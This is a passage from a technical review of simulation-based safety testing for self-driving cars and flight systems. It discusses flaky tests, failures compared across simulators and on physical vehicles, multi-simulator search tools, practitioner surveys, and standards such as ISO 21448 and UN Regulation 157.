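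1. Describe each test by many features. They used 19 for the shape of the road and 181 for how the car drove.
2. Keep the features that correlate with failure, and group those that resemble one another.
3. Choose the combination of features that best predicts the results, which in this case contained ten.
4. Place every test on a two-dimensional map, so that failures and passes separate as clearly as possible and each feature changes steadily across the map.

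Failures were common on roads with a long straight section followed by a sharp bend, where the car gained speed and then had to steer abruptly. A tool that produces many such roads will do well against this driving program, but a slower car that steers by camera may have trouble with other roads. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues expect a different driving system, simulator or definition of failure to change which features matter. The competition rules also excluded junctions, and the roads had no other traffic, so we cannot tell from the map how the tools would rank in a city.

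The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which roads would cause failures. Using all ten features, the best classifier was right about 95.8% of the roads it flagged. However, five of these features describe how the car drove, so a tester knows them only after running the simulation. With road features alone, the classifier was right about 91.1% of the roads it flagged and found 86.9% of the failures. The 91.1% depends on the equal mix of failures and passes in the data. In the full collection of more than 32,000 roads, fewer than one in ten failed. At the same error rates, only about half of the roads flagged there would fail, which is still about five times the share among randomly chosen roads.

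Researchers need to run the same methods on many systems to learn whether a ranking holds more widely. This has been difficult because they built their tools for different simulators. Two search tools, AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, depend on LGSVL, which has not been maintained since early 2022. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) connects five testing methods and 12 driving systems to CARLA through one scenario format. It separates the testing method, the simulation and the driving system, and can run many simulations in parallel.

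Cheng and colleagues have shown only examples of failures, including one in which a driving system mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and did not move. They plan a systematic comparison but have not yet published it. Shared software would not guarantee a fair comparison, since MORLOT and its random baseline also ran in the same program. The researchers would have to check that every method uses the same oracle. With 20 four-hour runs for each pairing, as in the MORLOT replication, testing all 12 systems with the five methods and a random baseline would take 5,760 hours, or 24 days on ten machines.

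## Repeating found failures in other simulators and on the road

The tools in a competition all run in the same simulator, so their ranking does not show whether the failures they find would also occur in another simulator or on the road. A simulator can model road grip, camera images or brake timing inaccurately, and some of the failures it produces then come from those inaccuracies rather than from the system under test.

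Random testing encounters simulator errors in proportion to how common they are. Suppose the braking system really fails in 0.1% of scenarios, and in another 0.1% the simulated pedestrian sinks into the road, where the camera cannot see her. About half of the collisions random testing finds are then real. An adaptive search moves towards whatever scores badly, and a collision with an invisible pedestrian scores as badly as any other. If the search reaches those scenarios first and stays there, all 500 of the collisions it finds may be false.

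A simulator can also hide failures. If its roads are never slippery, no search will find the scenarios in which the car skids.

Engineers can repeat a failing test in the same simulator to see whether it failed by chance. Repeating it in a second simulator can expose quirks of the first, and repeating it on a physical vehicle can expose errors that both simulators share.

### The same test in the same simulator

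A *flaky test* is one whose verdict can change when it is repeated unchanged. In theory, a simulator started from the same random seed produces the same run every time. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), physics calculations, image rendering and programs running at the same time can still make runs differ.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) report in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* that Amini and colleagues (2024) found flaky tests to be quite common in simulated driving. One possible cause is the timing of messages between the driving system and the simulator. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a few runs whether a test is flaky.

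Estimates of how many tests are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failing test, and excluded them from its dataset. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky.

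Random variation misleads a search even when it changes no pass/fail verdict. Suppose 100 scenarios all have a true minimum distance of 3 m, but the distance measured in each run varies with a standard deviation of 1 m. The lowest of the 100 measured distances will be about 0.5 m on average. An evolutionary search would choose that scenario as a parent, though it is no more dangerous than the other 99. A second run would probably give a distance near 3 m.

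Repeating every test takes a long time. If a scenario fails in one run out of ten, an engineer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once, which takes almost ten hours at 20 minutes per run. Repeating only the failures and near misses that the search reports is faster, although it misses scenarios that can fail but happened to pass the first time.

### The same test in a second simulator

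In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a pedestrian-detection system that warns the driver but does not brake, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They removed buildings and shadows from the scene to make the simulators as similar as possible, and varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed.

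They ran the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II 40 times in each simulator, for 150 minutes each time, and kept ten scenarios per run. A scenario was *critical* if the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or within half a second of a collision. It was *unsafe* if PeVi also missed the pedestrian. The two simulators produced almost the same number of unsafe scenarios, 229 and 236 out of 400. The researchers then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other:

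| Found in | Repeated in | Unsafe scenarios | Unsafe again | Critical, but pedestrian detected | No longer critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

An engineer could conclude that failures usually recur or that they usually don't, depending on which simulator the search used. Of the 171 PreScan scenarios in which PeVi had detected the pedestrian, 38 (22%) became unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, so an unsafe result in PreScan raised the chance of an unsafe result in Pro-SiVIC only from 22% to 34%. By contrast, none of the 164 such scenarios from Pro-SiVIC became unsafe in PreScan.

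The explanations of the failures differed too. Borg and colleagues trained a decision tree on each simulator's results. In PreScan, most unsafe scenarios involved a car going faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction and speed mattered most. The only pattern common to both was that PeVi missed the pedestrian whenever the car drove at 72 km/h or more. Engineers who used only one simulator might have spent time on a weakness that does not appear in the other.

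Some scores changed less than others between simulators. When the researchers repeated Pro-SiVIC's scenarios in PreScan, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the warning area in front of the car changed by at most 1 m in 87% of cases. The smallest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of cases. This score depends on the simulated sensor, and PeVi sets it to 4 seconds when the sensor detects nothing. Borg and colleagues recommend scores that depend less on a simulator's internal workings.

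The experiment cannot show which simulator was closer to reality. The simulators also used different pedestrians, a man who swung his arms in PreScan and a woman who ran like a sprinter in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi failed to receive about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages, so the researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

### Physical vehicles

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a simulated car with a physical one at 1:16 scale. Three neural networks steered both cars around a closed track without traffic. The researchers ran 642 tests with two kinds of disturbance to the camera images: corruptions, which imitate poor image quality, and adversarial examples.

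Corrupted images caused more failures, and more serious ones, in the physical car than in the simulator. Adversarial examples, however, misled the networks more easily in the simulator, and the failures they caused there did not correlate with failures of the physical car. Because the simulator understates one risk and overstates the other, an engineer can't correct its results by a single factor.

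The steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths were not. Offline tests of the steering angle would have missed this difference.

The physical car had no instrument to measure its position on the track, so Stocco and colleagues estimated it from the camera images. They used a generative model to make simulated images look real, then trained a second network to estimate position from these images, using the correct positions from the simulator. Errors in this estimate could affect the comparison of paths.

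They also measured each network's uncertainty by randomly switching off some of its neurons, repeating the calculation and recording how much the steering angle varied. They could halve the number of physical tests by using the uncertainty measured in the simulator to choose which tests to repeat physically.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, and built a detailed copy of a Californian test track in the LGSVL simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A run failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

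About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests failed. The researchers chose seven tests for the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road:

| Result in the simulator | Tests | Runs on the track | Failures on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failing tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, surrounded by passing tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator helped to choose useful track tests, since 63% of the runs that repeated a simulated failure also failed, compared with 7% of the others. One run ended in a collision because Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. However, only eight runs repeated a simulated failure, so the 95% confidence interval for the 63% is about 24% to 91%, even if the runs were independent.

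The 63% also does not measure how often failures found by adaptive search recur, because Fremont and colleagues sampled their simulated tests at random. They then chose two failures from the main cluster and left out failures that the track equipment could not easily reproduce. An adaptive search might have returned more failures caused by quirks of the simulator.

Physical tests can be flaky too. In one test that passed in the simulator, the smallest distance on the track ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs. Part of the variation may come from the dummy, which a person started when a timer ran out. The researchers also re-simulated four of the track runs five times each. The simulated paths were much closer to each other than to the path on the track, but they were not identical. LGSVL is deterministic, so the differences between them came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

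Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete about 25 runs. At that rate, repeating 500 failures once each would take ten full days of testing after the initial set-up, so engineers need a way to remove false failures before track testing.

### Digital siblings and ensembles

Some companies build a *digital twin*, a simulator that copies one particular vehicle closely. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, note that this can take up to five years. They propose using two general-purpose simulators instead, which they call *digital siblings*:

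1. Train or adjust the steering network so that it can drive in both simulators.
2. Run a separate search in each simulator and record the results on a feature map of road shapes and driving behaviour.
3. Run the roads from each search in the other simulator, so that both have driven all of them.
4. Combine the two maps, and report a failure only where the simulators agree.

Keeping only the failures that occur in both simulators removes some false failures but also misses more real ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 roads cause real failures, and that each simulator reproduces 80% of these but also fails on 10% of the safe roads. One simulator reports 40 real failures and 95 false ones. If the simulators' errors are independent, both report the same 32 real failures and about 10 false ones, so the share of reported failures that are real rises from 30% to 77%. If both simulators make the same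 errors, requiring a failure in both doesn't remove any false ones.

Biagiola and colleagues tested three steering networks in two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, and compared the results with those from a digital twin of a 1:16 scale electric car. Combining the two simulators' results predicted failures in the twin better than using either simulator alone. However, the twin is itself a simulator, and Stocco and colleagues found large differences between simulated and physical cars even with a faithful twin.

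With digital siblings, each search uses only one simulator until it finishes, so it can waste hours refining roads that fail only in that simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco therefore built MultiSim, a tool that uses both simulators during the search. It runs every road in both and tries to minimise three things: the score in the first simulator, the score in the second, and the difference between them. A road with a low score in only one simulator is less likely to become a parent of new roads. MultiSim also replaces some weak roads with random ones in each round, and at the end it keeps only the roads that failed in both simulators.

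The MultiSim study tested three lane-keeping systems using pairs drawn from three simulators, and counted a failure as confirmed if it also occurred in the remaining simulator. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were confirmed, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. More than half of the single-simulator failures were therefore specific to some simulators. MultiSim also found, on average, up to 3.4 times as many confirmed failures as digital siblings.

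MultiSim was faster than digital siblings with BeamNG and Donkey, but slower with BeamNG and Udacity. Running every road in both simulators takes time, so the researchers added a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, and skipped those roads. This raised the median number of confirmed failures and made the results vary less between runs.

### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive simulator

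Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use a similar prediction for a different purpose, to save time in a detailed simulator. Their cheap simulators give the driving system the exact positions of other road users and simplify how the car moves. The expensive ones, CARLA and BeamNG.tech, simulate the vehicle's physics in detail, and CARLA also supplies sensor data for the system to interpret. The method has two phases:

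1. Run a set of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts agree.
2. Train a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings, such as the pedestrian's speed, how likely the simulators are to agree.
3. Start an evolutionary search. Run each new scenario in the cheap simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and otherwise in the expensive one.
4. Use the resulting scores to select parents, whichever simulator they came from, and continue until the time runs out.

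The researchers then repeated failures from the cheap simulator in the expensive one and counted only those that recurred. They tested Autoware Mini, a small version of the Autoware driving system, on emergency braking and on a slower car cutting in. They also tested the motion planner FrenetiX on motorway lane changes. They compared SimFusion with searches in one simulator and with a surrogate-assisted search, which skips the simulation when the surrogate's prediction is certain enough. Each method had six runs per scenario. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per run:

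| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the compute-intensive simulator alone, and it used 31% fewer runs of that simulator during the search. It also covered more groups of similar failures in every scenario. For emergency braking, however, its failures were spread less evenly over these groups, with an entropy of 0.43 compared with 0.80 for the compute-intensive simulator alone.

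The two simulators produced the same result for 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones. Most of these matches were passes, since only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Depending on the driving system and the direction of the comparison, between 6.5% and 25.4% of the failures in one simulator recurred in the other. The published figures also imply that at least 82% of the Autoware scenarios and 74% of the FrenetiX ones passed in the more compute-intensive simulator, so predicting a pass every time would have matched its results more often than the less compute-intensive simulator did.

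Sorokin and colleagues write that the low-compute simulators missed failures more often than they produced false ones, but their precision and recall figures imply the opposite. They also checked for missed failures directly by running a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-compute simulator in the high-compute one, where 20% of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed.

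It is less clear why SimFusion found so many more failures. For emergency braking, it ran only 14% more tests than the search in the slower simulator but found more than three times as many failures. For cutting in, it found more failures with slightly fewer tests, so saved time cannot be the main reason. Scores from the faster simulator may have guided the search toward tests more likely to reveal failures.

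Most of SimFusion's improvement seems to come from mixing the two simulators, although the ablation is good evidence that the classifier also helps. SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random instead of using the classifier. The FrenetiX result implies that random choice found about 36 failures per run, still more than twice as many as the more compute-intensive simulator found alone.

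The time needed per failure also depends on how often engineers can reuse the classifier. For emergency braking, SimFusion needed 44 seconds of search per confirmed failure, not counting the extra runs that confirmed it. Collecting the paired runs for training took 7.4 hours, which raises the time per failure to 62 seconds when spread over six searches. With only one search, it would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds for the slower simulator alone. With two searches, SimFusion would be faster.

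In this experiment, a failure counts as confirmed if it occurs in CARLA or BeamNG.tech, even if it has not been reproduced on a road. Both driving systems also run on research vehicles, so researchers could try to repeat a sample of the confirmed failures on a test track, as Fremont and colleagues did.

### Simulators that generate video

Some newer simulators use a *world model*, a neural network that generates what the car's cameras would see next, given how the car has moved. A tester can describe a scene in words, such as a pedestrian crossing at night in the rain. But the network may generate a dry street in daylight instead, or make a vehicle suddenly appear, so a collision is not necessarily caused by a failure of the driving system.

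Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a way to account for these errors. Their method labels each run as a safe run, a dangerous situation, a failure of the driving system, a repeat of an earlier failure, a run that lacks the requested conditions, or an *artefact*, which is an event that the simulator caused. It then calculates coverage from the requested conditions $\Omega_{\text{req}}$ and the conditions $\Omega_{\text{valid}}$ that occurred in at least one run that was neither a repeat nor an artefact:

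$$C_{\text{valid}} = \frac{|\Omega_{\text{valid}} \cap \Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|}$$

Suppose an engineer requests 12 combinations of weather and traffic. Nine appear in the generated runs, but three of these appear only in runs with artefacts. Coverage is then 6/12, or 50%, although the simulator generated 75% of the combinations.

Cui and colleagues applied the accounting to DriveArena, which combines a traffic simulator with a video-generating network. They made 360 requests, using two driving systems (VAD and UniAD), six descriptions and runs of 5 or 7.5 seconds. The simulator completed 304 (84%) and only partly completed the other 56. VAD completed all 90 of its short runs, while UniAD completed only 58 of its 90 long ones. These figures measure how often the software produced a full run. The researchers did not separately check how often the requested rain or fog appeared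 in the images.

Their count of artefacts comes from a conventional traffic simulator, not a video model. Of 1,219 events that looked dangerous, 230 were failures of the driving system, 299 were dangerous situations without a confirmed failure, and 690 were artefacts, such as emergency stops where the map had a gap. An engineer who counted both the failures and the artefacts as failures would have been wrong about three quarters of them.

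Cui and colleagues then selected 100 of these events in several ways. Choosing only for coverage gave 17 failures and 58 artefacts or invalid events, while WM-Cov gave 99 failures and no artefacts. But WM-Cov's selection rule penalises events labelled as artefacts, and the researchers used the same labels to count the remaining artefacts, so this result mainly shows that the rule works as intended. Choosing the events with the highest risk scores gave 100 failures and no artefacts, but these events covered fewer kinds of situation.

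The labels need checking. The researchers reviewed 141 events and confirmed every artefact label, but the original and reviewed labels matched exactly in only 41% of cases, mainly because of disagreement over which failures were repeats. The number of distinct failures is therefore much less certain than the number of artefacts.

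## Reports from industry, practitioner surveys and standards

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who tested systems to study the methods. Accounts of engineers using adaptive testing while developing a product are much rarer, and two of the most detailed come from aviation.

### Two aircraft systems

Lee and colleagues were part of the team that validated ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system. They don't credit adaptive stress testing with any change to the system's design, and the developers already knew about the clearest flaw the testing exposed. In one set of about 293,000 simulated encounters, ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than the older TCAS, but the earlier warnings needed to prevent the rarer collisions would have reduced that advantage.

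The estimates of overall risk came from large sets of simulated encounters, one with more than 75 million. The adaptive search added examples of how the remaining collisions could happen. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested part of a commercial flight management system that was still under development. Several of the researchers worked for General Electric. The component they tested, a trajectory predictor, turns a list of waypoints into a path for the autopilot. The length of each turn should equal its radius times its angle, and a difference of more than 10 feet counted as a failure. The search chose 12 waypoints and the winds for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Each method had 5,000 runs:

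| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | run 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 |
| Random waypoints | 5 | run 128 |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |

The 4,394 failures represent far fewer distinct problems. Many occurred because two consecutive waypoints were identical, and after about 500 runs the search mostly exploited failures it had already found. The lead in finding the first failure is also weak evidence, because the table shows only one campaign per method. If random waypoints fail 0.1% of the time, random testing finds a failure within 61 runs in about 6% of campaigns.

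Moss and colleagues also changed the reward to make the search favour large errors. A run without a failure scores $\log p - d$, where $p$ is the run's probability and $d$ measures how far it was from failing. A failure scores $100(\log p - d)$, with $d$ zero or negative. This can penalise small errors, because multiplying by 100 lowers the score whenever $\log p - d$ is negative. For example, if $\log p$ is −60, a failure with a $d$ of −20 scores −4,000, while a passing run with a $d$ of 400 scores −460. The search may therefore have avoided small errors that engineers would also want to know about.

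During development, engineers normally test the predictor on routes from the navigation database. All 5,000 such routes tested here passed. If they were independent random draws, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.06% of published routes fail, so the failures may be very rare on them. But adaptive stress testing also found failures that every other method missed, in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one, two waypoints were 486 feet apart and the predicted turn continued about three nautical miles past its intended end.

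The researchers passed the failures to the system's engineers but report no resulting fix. To learn whether such an error would affect a flight, the engineers would have to simulate the whole flight management system, including the guidance that follows the predicted path.

### Defects in open-source driving software

Kim and colleagues traced the failures that SafePlanner found in simulations of Apollo 7.0 to 15 root causes, using the planner's internal messages and data from the simulator. Their patches for four of these causes worked without apparent side effects, which is good evidence that they had identified those four correctly. A fix by Baidu's own developers would be stronger evidence, because they might consider some of the behaviour acceptable or see side effects that the researchers missed.

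*Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Garcia and co-workers of 16,851 code changes and 499 reported issues in Apollo and Autoware. Garcia's team grouped the developers' recorded bugs under 13 root causes, including wrong conditions, wrongly implemented algorithms and errors in how parallel processes interact. A search that varies only roads and traffic cannot control the timing of parallel processes, so it would find errors in their interaction mainly by chance.

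SafePlanner could have missed some of the planner's failures. Its tests ran 84% of the planner's functions but covered only 63% of the possible outcomes of decisions in the code. They left out valet parking, pulling over at the destination and yield signs. The tool also recognised a failure only if the car collided, became stuck or did not complete its route.

Engineers can't tell from a list of defects how many remain, but they could make a rough estimate by running a second, independent method. Suppose it found 12 root causes, 9 of which were among SafePlanner's 15. SafePlanner would then have found three quarters of the second method's causes. If it had found the same share of all causes, the total would be 15/0.75 = 20. The two methods together would have found 18, leaving about two undiscovered. The estimate is too low if some defects are easy for both methods to find and others are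 hard for both, which is likely when both use the same simulator and oracle.

The same uncertainty affects the ACAS X results. The search found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 encounters between two aircraft. Lee and colleagues note that in such cases a collision may have been impossible from the starting position, or the search may have failed to find one.

### Methods at one car maker

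*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes how 21 practitioners at an unnamed car maker assessed published research on testing. Two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars. The practitioners first proposed 12 open questions, and five people rated their importance. The two highest-rated questions were how to test an *end-to-end* system, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The researchers then selected 17 papers from 1,389 search results and presented them at a workshop.

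Sixteen of the papers were about generating dangerous scenarios. One used *subset simulation*, a form of multilevel splitting, to estimate the failure probability. The practitioners said the company already used similar techniques, but that these were limited by scenarios with many variables. This is direct testimony that a car maker uses adaptive sampling, but it comes from the company's own staff, and the paper gives no figures for failures found or simulations saved.

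The practitioners valued a method that calculates the hardest scenarios a car could still handle, given its braking distance and acceleration. A collision in such a scenario reveals a weakness, because the car could have avoided it. The practitioners were less convinced by MORLOT, whose scenarios they found hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. They also doubted that adding a pattern of changed pixels to a video imitates anything a camera would record.

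The practitioners took another artificial-looking attack more seriously: a pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt to mislead the driving system. They had seen similar failures in practice, when the colour of someone's clothes blended into the background and the system missed part or all of the person. A tester who excluded every strange-looking image could therefore miss clues to real failures.

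Some obstacles came mostly from the company's data and tools. Many of its scenarios were recordings of real drives, which engineers could not freely change, and its tools did not yet support large-scale simulation of arbitrary scenarios. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods. They judged most of the papers from a presentation, so their approval shows interest but does not show that the methods worked on the company's cars.

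### What practitioners say they need

Surveys reach more people but rely on respondents' accounts of their own work. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discussed current practice with four professionals, then wrote a questionnaire with 107 questions. They sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses and kept 90 complete ones. Ten pilot responses brought the total to 100, of which 59% came from research institutes. They then asked some respondents open questions about what current testing lacked.

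Lou and colleagues had interviewed developers at ten companies and collected 100 survey responses, 54% of them from research institutes. They asked respondents to rate four needs that the interviews had identified. The table compares the two surveys:

| Need | Lou and colleagues: rated important or very important | Liao and colleagues: raised in follow-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding more rare or unexpected situations | 63% | 59% |
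| Help with labelling data | 68% | not listed |
| Help with building complex scenarios | 51% | not listed |
| Faster testing | 48% | not listed |
| Simulations closer to real driving | not listed | 51% |
| Better test criteria | not listed | 30% |
| Defences against attacks | not listed | 26% |

Respondents in both surveys care about rare situations, but the similar percentages measure different things. People are more likely to call a listed need important than to mention it unprompted. Liao and colleagues describe only 27 follow-up participants, but their percentages correspond to 43, 37, 22 and 19 out of 73, so the percentages may be shares of answers rather than of people.

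Companies need rare situations for testing but do not necessarily use adaptive search to find them. In 2021, Lou and colleagues concluded that the usual way to find more was to drive further on real roads. In the 2025 survey, search-based testing of individual modules was more common in research institutes than in companies, while both groups used expert knowledge and recorded data about equally. For testing whole systems, 72% of respondents used scenarios based on expert knowledge.

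Building the scenarios also takes work. Lou and colleagues cite a simple lane-cutting scenario that needed 258 lines of code in OpenSCENARIO, a common format. Language models could reduce this effort, but 76% of the relevant follow-up answers in the 2025 survey described model-generated scenarios as inaccurate. Some of these scenarios broke physical laws, for example by having a car reach 100 mph instantly.

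Two interview studies give more detail from inside companies. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, 2023) draws on 13 interviews at seven companies in Sweden. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts and did not check the practitioners' accounts against the companies' test records.

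One of the nine warned that scenarios generated by optimisation or AI can stop resembling real driving. Another described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and that engineers struggled to reproduce. Nobody interviewed had a general solution to this problem. A third pointed out that a model can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a car's computer. A search that tests the original model in a simulator may then find failures that the car does not have and miss others that it does.

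None of the nine described a single threshold for enough testing. They combined requirements, coverage, distance driven and engineering judgement, and sometimes time or money determined how much they tested. A tester at the other extreme in the 2025 survey could satisfy one measure and still have a poor system. One respondent to that survey observed that a car may have a low collision rate because it often brakes hard, which increases the risk that another car hits it from behind.

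### What standards require

Final certification of airborne software follows DO-178C, under which engineers derive tests from written requirements. Moss and colleagues presented adaptive stress testing as an addition to these tests during development. Deriving tests from requirements is harder for a learned component because nobody can fully specify its task. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, therefore also covers the conditions in which a component will operate, the data that represent them, and the component's behaviour in unusual conditions.

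For cars, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working detector fails to recognise someone in a dark coat. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Manufacturers have to show that the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. An adaptive search can find previously unknown hazards, but the number it finds does not show how much risk remains. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components, including their training data and the argument that they are safe.

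UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. Its guidance includes a model of an attentive driver, used to help decide which collisions the system should prevent. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Dynasto's rules assume a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, so a collision that counts as the tested car's fault under those rules could be unavoidable for the modelled driver.

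These documents allow manufacturers to include adaptive search in their evidence, but do not require it or set a general coverage percentage that would show a system to be safe. A manufacturer that relies on a search must therefore justify its simulator, its range of scenarios and its decision to stop searching. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Anthony Corso, lead author of the survey of black-box methods, said that searches of whole systems were not yet enough on their own for formal approval. He considered it more promising to test components separately and use their failures to assess the whole system.
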